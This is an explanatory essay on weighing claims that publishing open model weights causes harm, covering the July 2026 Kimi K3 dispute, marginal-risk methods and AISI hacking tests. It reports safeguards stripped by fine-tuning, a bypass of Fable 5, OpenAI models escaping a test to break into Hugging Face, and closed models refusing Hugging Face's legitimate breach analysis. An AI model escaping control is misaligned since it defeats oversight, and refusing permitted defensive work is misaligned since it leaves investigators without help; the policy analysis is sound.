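# Judging claims that releasing open model weights causes harm

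## What open weights are and who disputes their release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A language model produces a reply by converting the user's text into numbers and combining them with its weights in a long series of calculations. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid connection for programmers. The strongest models of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Meta's Llama 2 is an open-weight model, and so is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

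People disagree about whether developers should publish model weights. Some researchers and companies warn that published weights help criminals and terrorists carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or produce sexual images of real people. Others answer that releasing weights supports competition and research, and that several of the companies giving these warnings sell closed models and would profit from limits on their rivals. By early 2024, the US Department of Commerce was under orders to report to the President on open weights, and the European Union had partly exempted open models from its AI Act (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*).

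### Safeguards and fine-tuning

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its developer makes the weights widely available, even if the code and training data stay private and the licence forbids some uses. Weights that are free to download can still cost money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run. Companies that want to use such a model generally have to rent chips from a cloud provider (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Many image generators, however, run on a laptop or a phone.

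Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. Developers build some into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. Others run on the developer's servers, where filters screen requests and replies, monitoring detects suspicious patterns, and the company can ban accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters, monitoring or bans.

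The trained refusals are also fragile, because they can be removed by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own documents so that it answers customers better, but the same method can train the model to stop refusing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cited research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that customers can use it to weaken those models' refusals too. In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, and Gordon reported that the US government then temporarily put export controls on it.

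### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open-weight models apart. The lead authors work at Princeton and Stanford. Some co-authors have a stake in openness because they work at Meta, Mozilla AI or Hugging Face, a website where people upload and download models. The list is hardly controversial, and both sides in the 2026 dispute rely on parts of it.

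Almost anyone can obtain open weights, even when the developer tries to restrict who gets them. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in March 2023 but could not enforce the limit. Using open weights still requires skill and money for computing.

With open weights, users can customise a model more freely by fine-tuning it, compressing it or cutting parts out of it. Developers of closed models allow some of this, but they set the terms and prices.

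Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which matters in medicine, finance and security work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in to its systems in July 2026, closed models refused to handle the attackers' code because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders. According to Uren, the company then ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had switched off their safeguards.

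A developer can ask a website to take the weights down, which stops further downloads there. But the developer cannot withdraw the copies people already have, and those people can share them.

The developer of an open-weight model does not see what users do with it. If users run it through a specialised hosting company, the developer and the host could arrange some oversight, but this is much harder when they run it on a private machine.

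Kapoor and colleagues attribute the benefits of open weights to access, customisation and local use. These let more people decide what a model may and may not do, let firms build products on confidential data, and let outsiders study how a model works. They also increase competition among firms that build on models, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will make the chip market less concentrated. They attribute the risks chiefly to developers being unable to recall released weights and having little ability to monitor their use.

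The same properties of open weights can be both useful and dangerous. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a neglected language, but it has also let people generate sexual images of particular individuals. Running a model locally protects a patient's records and hides an attacker's requests equally well. Developers cannot recall released weights, which also means that scientists can repeat experiments on models that developers would otherwise have retired. A government therefore cannot order developers to publish weights with only the useful properties. It can decide which models they may publish, or act against hosts, uploaders and users after release.

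### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said K3 performed competitively with Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while Anthropic charged $50. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so for the first eleven days of the argument outsiders could use K3 only through a service, like any closed model.

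A report emerged on 20 July that the US government might ban advanced Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had drafted or considered several such measures the year before, but that colleagues who feared harm to innovation had stopped them all. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source, as quoted, did not name the companies.

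Later that week officials also accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described the administration as defending open weights in general while threatening sanctions over what it called theft. Whether Moonshot copied Fable is a question about property, and the answer would be the same if Moonshot had kept its weights private. It is therefore little help in judging whether publishing the weights helps anyone do harm.

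Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), on 24 July. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported the same day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend.

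OpenAI's signature was the more surprising of the two. Shortly before, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open weights, although an OpenAI spokesperson also told Axios that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness. More companies signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed over 270 names, but not Anthropic's.

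Anthropic replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

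In early August, the White House completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme's text rules out reading it as a restriction on open models already released. The White House had not decided what to do about Chinese models.

### What each side said about evidence

The two sides partly agree. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them on release, and that altered versions are hard to trace. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and accepted that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and about when the evidence on that should be available.

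The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find and repair weaknesses that a single company would miss. They cited no studies and relied mainly on the history of open-source software. That parallel is weaker than it looks because most users will want the corrected version when a software project issues one, but someone misusing a model has good reason to keep the old copy.

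The signatories' best-known phrase about evidence is narrower than later summaries of it. They claimed only that openness allows for testing and for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer. In a separate passage, they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Together, the two passages imply that a restriction should wait until someone has shown harm, but the signatories did not say how much harm or who would have to show it.

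Amodei rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. "Necessarily" was his word. The signatories had written that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, though they did state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. In biology, for example, he worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He offered no measurement of this risk. He wrote that testing before release should settle such questions, including whether open models pose a greater risk at all.

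Nobody can recall released weights, so if a government waits for demonstrated harm before it acts, the model that caused the harm will still be in circulation and the new rule will mostly affect later releases. Acting on tests before release means relying on a forecast, because a test can show that a model is able to find a software flaw, but not that anyone will use the model to rob a hospital.

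Mandatory testing could also amount to a ban on particular releases, even if its supporters oppose banning open weights as a category. In the main text of his post, Amodei doesn't specify what test result should block a release. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters on its servers and try again. An open-weight developer lacks that option because users can run the model without going through its servers. Amodei also acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global and included China. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a partial solution, making access to the American market depend on passing the tests. That would reach businesses and hosts but do much less about private downloads.

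### What each group sells

How a company earns its money partly predicts its position, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed. The table lists the main groups, and some companies belong in more than one row.

| Group | What it sells | Rule that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Processors for training and running models | Free release of weights, since more models in use means more demand for chips; fewer limits on exports |
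| Cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Rented computing power | Free release of weights, with no liability for hosting them |
| Closed-model developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Paid access to their own models | Limits on open or Chinese rivals; penalties for distillation |
| Open-model developers, such as Moonshot and Mistral | Hosted access to models that others can also download | Free release, with no licence or costly test beforehand |
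| Firms that build on others' models, such as Replit and Perplexity | Finished applications | Free release, Chinese models included, which keeps their costs down |

The companies' positions do not always match their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI may fear a government that dictates which models companies can offer, after having to work closely with officials before its own release in June. Nvidia's interest goes beyond selling chips. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models, according to Lü Qian of the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026). Amodei's rejection of a ban conflicts with his company's interest as given in the table. His call for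 action on distillation serves that interest, and mandatory testing may too, because a rich company can afford it more easily than a poor one, although he would exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities.

### The evidence a policymaker will see

People who argue for or against a restriction cite several kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself on set tasks. One test, published by British and American government testers on 23 July, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other leading models at cyber tasks. Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Incident records, which include court files, company reports on misuse and press investigations, describe harm that has already happened. Uploads to model hubs, the websites where people share models, include files that attack whoever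 loads them and models altered for abuse. Expert testimony is the judgement of scientists, officials and executives. The July letter and Amodei's reply are both expert testimony, since they contain arguments and predictions but no new measurement of harm.

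## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare it with

The claim that open weights enable cyberattacks is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. If investigators catch a criminal using an open-weight model, the claim looks right, even if the criminal would have managed just as well with a search engine. If they catch nobody, supporters of the claim can reply that the attacks are still to come. A policymaker can make the claim easier to test by asking which model it concerns, who would use it and with what resources, what harm they would cause and by what steps, and what the comparison is.

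In an invented example, a gang of five can run existing hacking tools but cannot write new ones, and has $20,000 to rent chips. Someone claims that the gang will break into more small companies in six months with Kimi K3's weights than with the best open-weight model published before K3. Researchers could test this claim, and it might turn out to be false.

### The parts of a testable claim

The model in the claim should be the version an attacker would use, which may differ from the one the developer published. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning them for harm and editing their weights, and to judge them by the most dangerous version that results. The framework's contributors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company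 that publishes open weights.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups by what they can do with a downloaded model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, while professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise that rival the original developer's. These groups also help each other. For example, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Anyone making a claim about unskilled criminals should therefore state whether the criminals alter the model themselves or depend on someone else to do it.

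"Cyberattack" is too broad to measure as a single harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks it into scenarios, each with an attacker of a given skill level, a type of target and a route of attack. In one, criminals enter a small company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copy and lock its data, and threaten to publish it. In another, they knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic. A model could greatly help attackers in one scenario while hardly helping at all in the other.

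It matters which step of an attack a model helps with, because some steps are bigger obstacles than others. Suppose a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, needs three steps to succeed. An employee opens a fake email (50% of the time), the malicious program gets past the company's defences (5%), and the company pays (40%). All three happen in 1% of attempts. A model that writes emails every employee opens raises the success rate only to 2%, while a model that gets the program past the defences half the time raises it to 10%. Proof that a model writes convincing emails is therefore weak evidence that it makes ransomware much more dangerous.

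The last detail, the comparison, turns a claim about risk into a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline might be web search, earlier open models or a closed release of the same model. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed by early 2025 that openness should be judged by marginal risk, though they agreed much less on which baseline to use.

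### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. They then used it to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different harm that people associate with open models, and these studies illustrate what each step requires.

**1. Identifying the threat.** The analyst names the misuse and describes who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised scam emails did this well, describing people with little skill who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cybersecurity the same year covered malware creation in broad terms and did not identify the attackers.

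**2. Measuring the existing risk.** Scams, propaganda and hacking all existed before open models, so the analyst has to find out how common and harmful they already were. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The modellers first estimate every number in a scenario as if nobody had a language model, using historical frequencies, past cases and incident reports. An expert in the field reviews the result, and the modellers then estimate what language models add.

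**3. The analyst should describe the existing defences and ask how well they work.** Defences include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties. In their 2023 study of whether open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, Gopal and colleagues mentioned that few researchers can assemble an influenza virus and that many people have some immunity to historical strains, but they left out controls on raw materials and on the benchtop machines that make DNA.

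**4. Evidence of marginal risk.** After identifying the existing risk and defences, the analyst asks what the open model changes. It may change nothing if it only repeats what is on Wikipedia, or if spam filters catch its scam emails as well as they catch those written by people. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. But propagandists also have to maintain false accounts and evade the platforms' moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues thought those costs probably outweigh the cost of writing. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to examine how well its safeguards work, since users can sometimes get round them.

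**5. How easily could society defend itself against the new risk?** Defences change after a release, and the model may improve them, for example by finding software flaws that developers can then fix. An analyst who assumes that defenders will do nothing overstates the risk, and may understate it by listing possible defences without checking whether they would work. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance, but gave no evidence that either would stop a determined and well-funded attacker.

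**6. Stating uncertainties and assumptions.** An assessment may depend on how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run, or how quickly criminals adapt. Readers can check such assumptions later if the analyst wrote them down, as Musser did, and as Ovadya and Whittlestone did in a 2019 study of voice-cloning scams.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of computer-generated child abuse images. They found that such images were still rare on the forums they examined, traced most of them to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and described how the images would burden moderators and police. They also discussed the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

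Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study can be incomplete without being flawed. Some of the seven studies never set out to compare open models with anything. Their gaps mean only that they cannot, on their own, prove that open models add risk, and they don't prove that the added risk is zero either. The grading is also limited, because the graders picked a single study for each harm and the marks are their own judgement.

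Later research has not filled the gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the risk of open models relative to closed ones as unclear, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps themselves, to two harms, and reached opposite verdicts.

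| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use free tools that find flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them | Abusers already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
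| Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own use of the same tools | Removal by social media platforms, with a non-profit group coordinating requests |
| Marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Fine-tuned models depict chosen individuals, non-experts can use them, and there are known victims |
| Ease of defence | Models also help defenders find flaws and spot attacks in progress | Nobody can realistically stop the spread of models that run on a phone, but authorities can act against specially tailored models and the images |
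| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, and can share images on small or encrypted platforms |
| Verdict in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The difference comes from what existed before and from what a closed model would have prevented. In both cases people can fine-tune the model and nobody can recall it, so those properties cannot explain it. Photoshop takes skill and time, whereas a fine-tuned image generator lets a beginner produce pictures of a particular classmate. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests fairly effectively.

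Blocking misuse is much harder with software flaws, because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Kapoor and colleagues gave the closed model ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a short piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, and asked what was wrong with it. Both found that the program copied data without checking whether it would fit. A programmer repairing the code would ask the same question, so the company behind a closed model cannot easily tell which users are criminals.

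The cyber verdict dates from February 2024 and is now in doubt. It relied partly on an absence of known cases, and on the assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far harder than finding a flaw in a few pasted lines of code. Closed models carried it out, so it is evidence of what models can do, not of what open release adds. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also noted that AI companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations. Policymakers cannot rely on either a low or a high verdict until someone repeats the six steps with current models. The image verdict has held up better because it was based on harm that had already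 happened.

Even a high marginal risk does not show that restricting weights is the right response. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable risk in the image case but thought that stopping the models from spreading was generally infeasible, because the models need so little computing power that many run on a phone or laptop. They recommended acting against models tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

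### How the baseline can decide the answer

In the earlier ransomware example, the attack succeeds in 1% of attempts. Suppose that is the rate with web search alone, and that it rises to 1.5% with a closed model whose safeguards mostly work, 3% with the last open-weight model, and 3.5% with a new open-weight model. These figures are invented, but they show how much the new model's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with.

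| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Added by the new model | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 2.5 percentage points | 250% |
| Guarded closed model | 1.5% | 2 percentage points | 133% |
| Last open-weight model | 3% | 0.5 percentage points | 17% |

An opponent of the release and the model's developer can agree about every measurement and still describe the model's effect differently. The opponent can truthfully say that attackers succeed three and a half times as often with the new model as with web search, and the developer can truthfully say that it raises attackers' success rate by half a percentage point over what they could already achieve.

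The right baseline depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to block this one release should compare it with the last open-weight model, because attackers will keep using that model if they cannot get the new one. Blocking the release therefore prevents half a point of risk. That remains true if the developer sells the new model as a closed service instead, since attackers will choose whichever tool works best for them. The two-point figure applies to a world where attackers have only guarded closed models, and no government can restore that world once capable weights are in circulation.

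Web search is the better baseline for measuring how much AI has raised the danger overall, for example when a health ministry is deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals. It also suits a government setting a limit for a whole series of releases. But a campaigner who uses the 2.5-point figure to argue for blocking a single model overstates the protection from that ban by a factor of five.

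If another developer is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, blocking this one lowers risk slightly for three months. That may be worthwhile if defenders will use the time to repair their systems, but the claim should then include the three-month limit.

Percentages can mislead even when everyone accepts the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the ransomware example, a rise of half a percentage point in the success rate means 50 more successful attacks a year if criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, but only one more every two years if they make 100. If a model makes attacks cheaper, criminals may also try more often, and comparing success rates alone will then understate the harm.

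### The baselines companies choose

Companies that build advanced models use different baselines in their published policies on severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, keeps the 2021 baseline for weapons but defines its lowest tier of cyber risk against publicly available resources, which change every month. Amazon's policy mentions public research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft's policy explicitly includes open-weight models that are already available.

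Meta's test was the hardest for a model to fail. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's February 2025 policy, under which a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". The new model in the ransomware example would pass easily, since attackers succeed in 3% of attempts without it. Almost any model only slightly better than its predecessors would also pass.

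*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, sorts these choices into two groups. A pre-AI baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 date, leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they were using, and asked them to specify it. A policymaker can ask anyone who says a release adds little risk to do the same.

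Tse and colleagues recommend setting the scrutiny of an open-weight model by how it compares with the best closed models: outside audits and the most intensive testing if it surpasses them, standard tests if it matches them, and lighter measures if it is well below them. This spares small developers a heavy burden. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have needed an outside audit one year might get only a light check the next, with its abilities unchanged. The lighter check is reasonable if defences have improved in the meantime or if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but not if the stronger closed models are well guarded, because attackers then cannot use most of what those models can do.

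### Small increases compound

Critics of marginal risk object that reviewers who rely on it can approve every release in a series while the total risk climbs. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the previous level. A reviewer who compares each model only with the last one sees ten small increases, but they compound to make the risk 63% higher than at the start. In the ransomware example, ten further releases that each added half a percentage point to the 3% rate would bring it to 8%, eight times the rate attackers achieve with web search.

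This is a mainstream worry. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive small increases can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging each open-weight release against the previous one, calling this a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that older industries usually estimate the total likelihood and severity of a harm, before and after precautions, while AI developers increasingly report only the difference from a baseline they choose.

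One reply is to keep assessing marginal risk but add a fixed limit on total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 argued that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and hold that level steady. A reviewer would then check both the risk each release adds and the total so far. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit.

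So far, few companies have defined tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave each of the twelve companies it graded less than 25% on this criterion. A fixed limit could also block a release that adds very little risk but pushes the total over the limit, while leaving the risk from all earlier releases in place. It would restrict a newcomer because earlier developers had already used up the allowance.

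Supporters of openness can also point out that the arithmetic assumes defences do not improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, the total ends slightly below where it started. The *International AI Safety Report* accepted that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Whether they will probably depends on the harm, since repairing software is quicker than developing a vaccine. The compounding objection is therefore a good reason to track the total risk, but a weaker reason to assume that it is rising at any particular rate.

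### A rival's release as an excuse

A company can also use marginal risk to justify weakening its own safeguards, by arguing that a competitor has already released something as dangerous. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that in October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to competitors' models in some way like this. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

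The clauses differ in strength. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions, requiring itself to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind said it might relax its protection against theft of a model's weights if public models with weaker security were about as capable.

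Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to defend, because a company gains little from spending heavily to guard its weights if anyone can download equally capable ones for free. But Williams and colleagues doubt that this reasoning extends to safeguards against misuse, because it works only if criminals know about the competitor's more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Running a large open-weight model takes equipment and skill, so some criminals who could misuse a closed chat service will never switch. Others may combine models with different strengths. Harms such as bad medical advice also grow with the number of people using a model, even if other models give bad advice too.

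A company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, and they have a commercial reason to think poorly of a competitor's precautions. Williams and colleagues remark that no aircraft manufacturer could expect a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. They also describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

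On the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs* makes the complaint more bluntly, calling marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to laboratories that run risky experiments on viruses and defend their poor security by pointing to other laboratories. A commenter on the post gave the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them create a 96% chance of at least one disaster, and the third raises it to 99.2%, an increase of only 3.2 points. Each of the three can claim to add only that much, but if they all go ahead on that basis, the chance is still 99.2%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that companies may behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

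The objection is sound when a company makes the comparison, but much less so when a government does. A company that uses a competitor's model to decide how careful to be is treating the competitor's carelessness as permission to be careless itself. A regulator who wants to know what blocking one model would achieve has to count the competitor's model, because it will still be available afterwards. A government can also bind all the developers in its territory at once, which no single company can do. The relevant comparison is then between the whole group with the rule and without it.

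These clauses also complicate the case against open weights. If a closed developer weakens its safeguards after a competitor publishes a capable model, some of the resulting harm will come through the closed model. An opponent of open release might count that harm as part of the marginal risk of open release. But the closed developer chose to weaken its safeguards, and a regulator could forbid that without restricting open weights.

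### Risks nobody has listed

The six steps begin with a named threat, so an analyst who follows them will miss any danger nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this. The omission matters more for open models than closed ones, because nobody can recall released weights when an unexpected problem appears.

Unknown risks are difficult to weigh. A policymaker who ignores them will learn of every surprise only after the weights are out. But if unknown risks are a reason to restrict one release, they are a reason to restrict every release, however weak the model, and no evidence could ever rebut that reason. It is more useful to ask whether anyone is looking for these risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta, among the twelve companies, had committed to searching for new kinds of risk after release.

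The framework also has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Kapoor and colleagues say that it is therefore not a complete method for deciding about releases. A policymaker who has established that a model raises the success rate of one kind of attack by half a percentage point still has to ask how the same model helps hospitals, researchers and the people defending against that attack.

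Developers can reduce unknown risks by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security organisations first tested the model under controlled conditions, then more people could use it through a service that Z.AI ran, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could still have changed the model or held it back. Staging takes a developer some time, and it doesn't protect against problems that people discover only after they have downloaded the weights.

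## Reading tests of what open models can do

Success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. In a cyber test, the task might be to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or to break through a simulated company network. Success does not show that anyone will try this against a real company, or that it would work there. Measuring how much a person gains from having the model requires an uplift study.

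A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule requiring proof of safety would therefore block closed models as well as open ones.

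### The frontier lag

The frontier lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

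AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight usually take an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

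AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this test, and the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

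AISI gave less weight to the network attacks because it has only a few. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because it lost track of a long task. The claim that the lag has shrunk is harder for outsiders to check because AISI did the 2025 testing internally.

A lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks: 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2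 was only four months behind Opus 4.6, but it scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether future open models will repeat the April jump.

AISI considers the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that their employer, Anthropic, used this time by first giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A short lag is a reason to speed up such work, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk of any one release.

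The open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair of models | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
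| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro against the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time. The costs per task also leave out tasks that were difficult for either model, so they indicate how cheap routine hacking has become but are a poor guide to the cost of a hard attack.

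### Two readings of the Kimi K3 results

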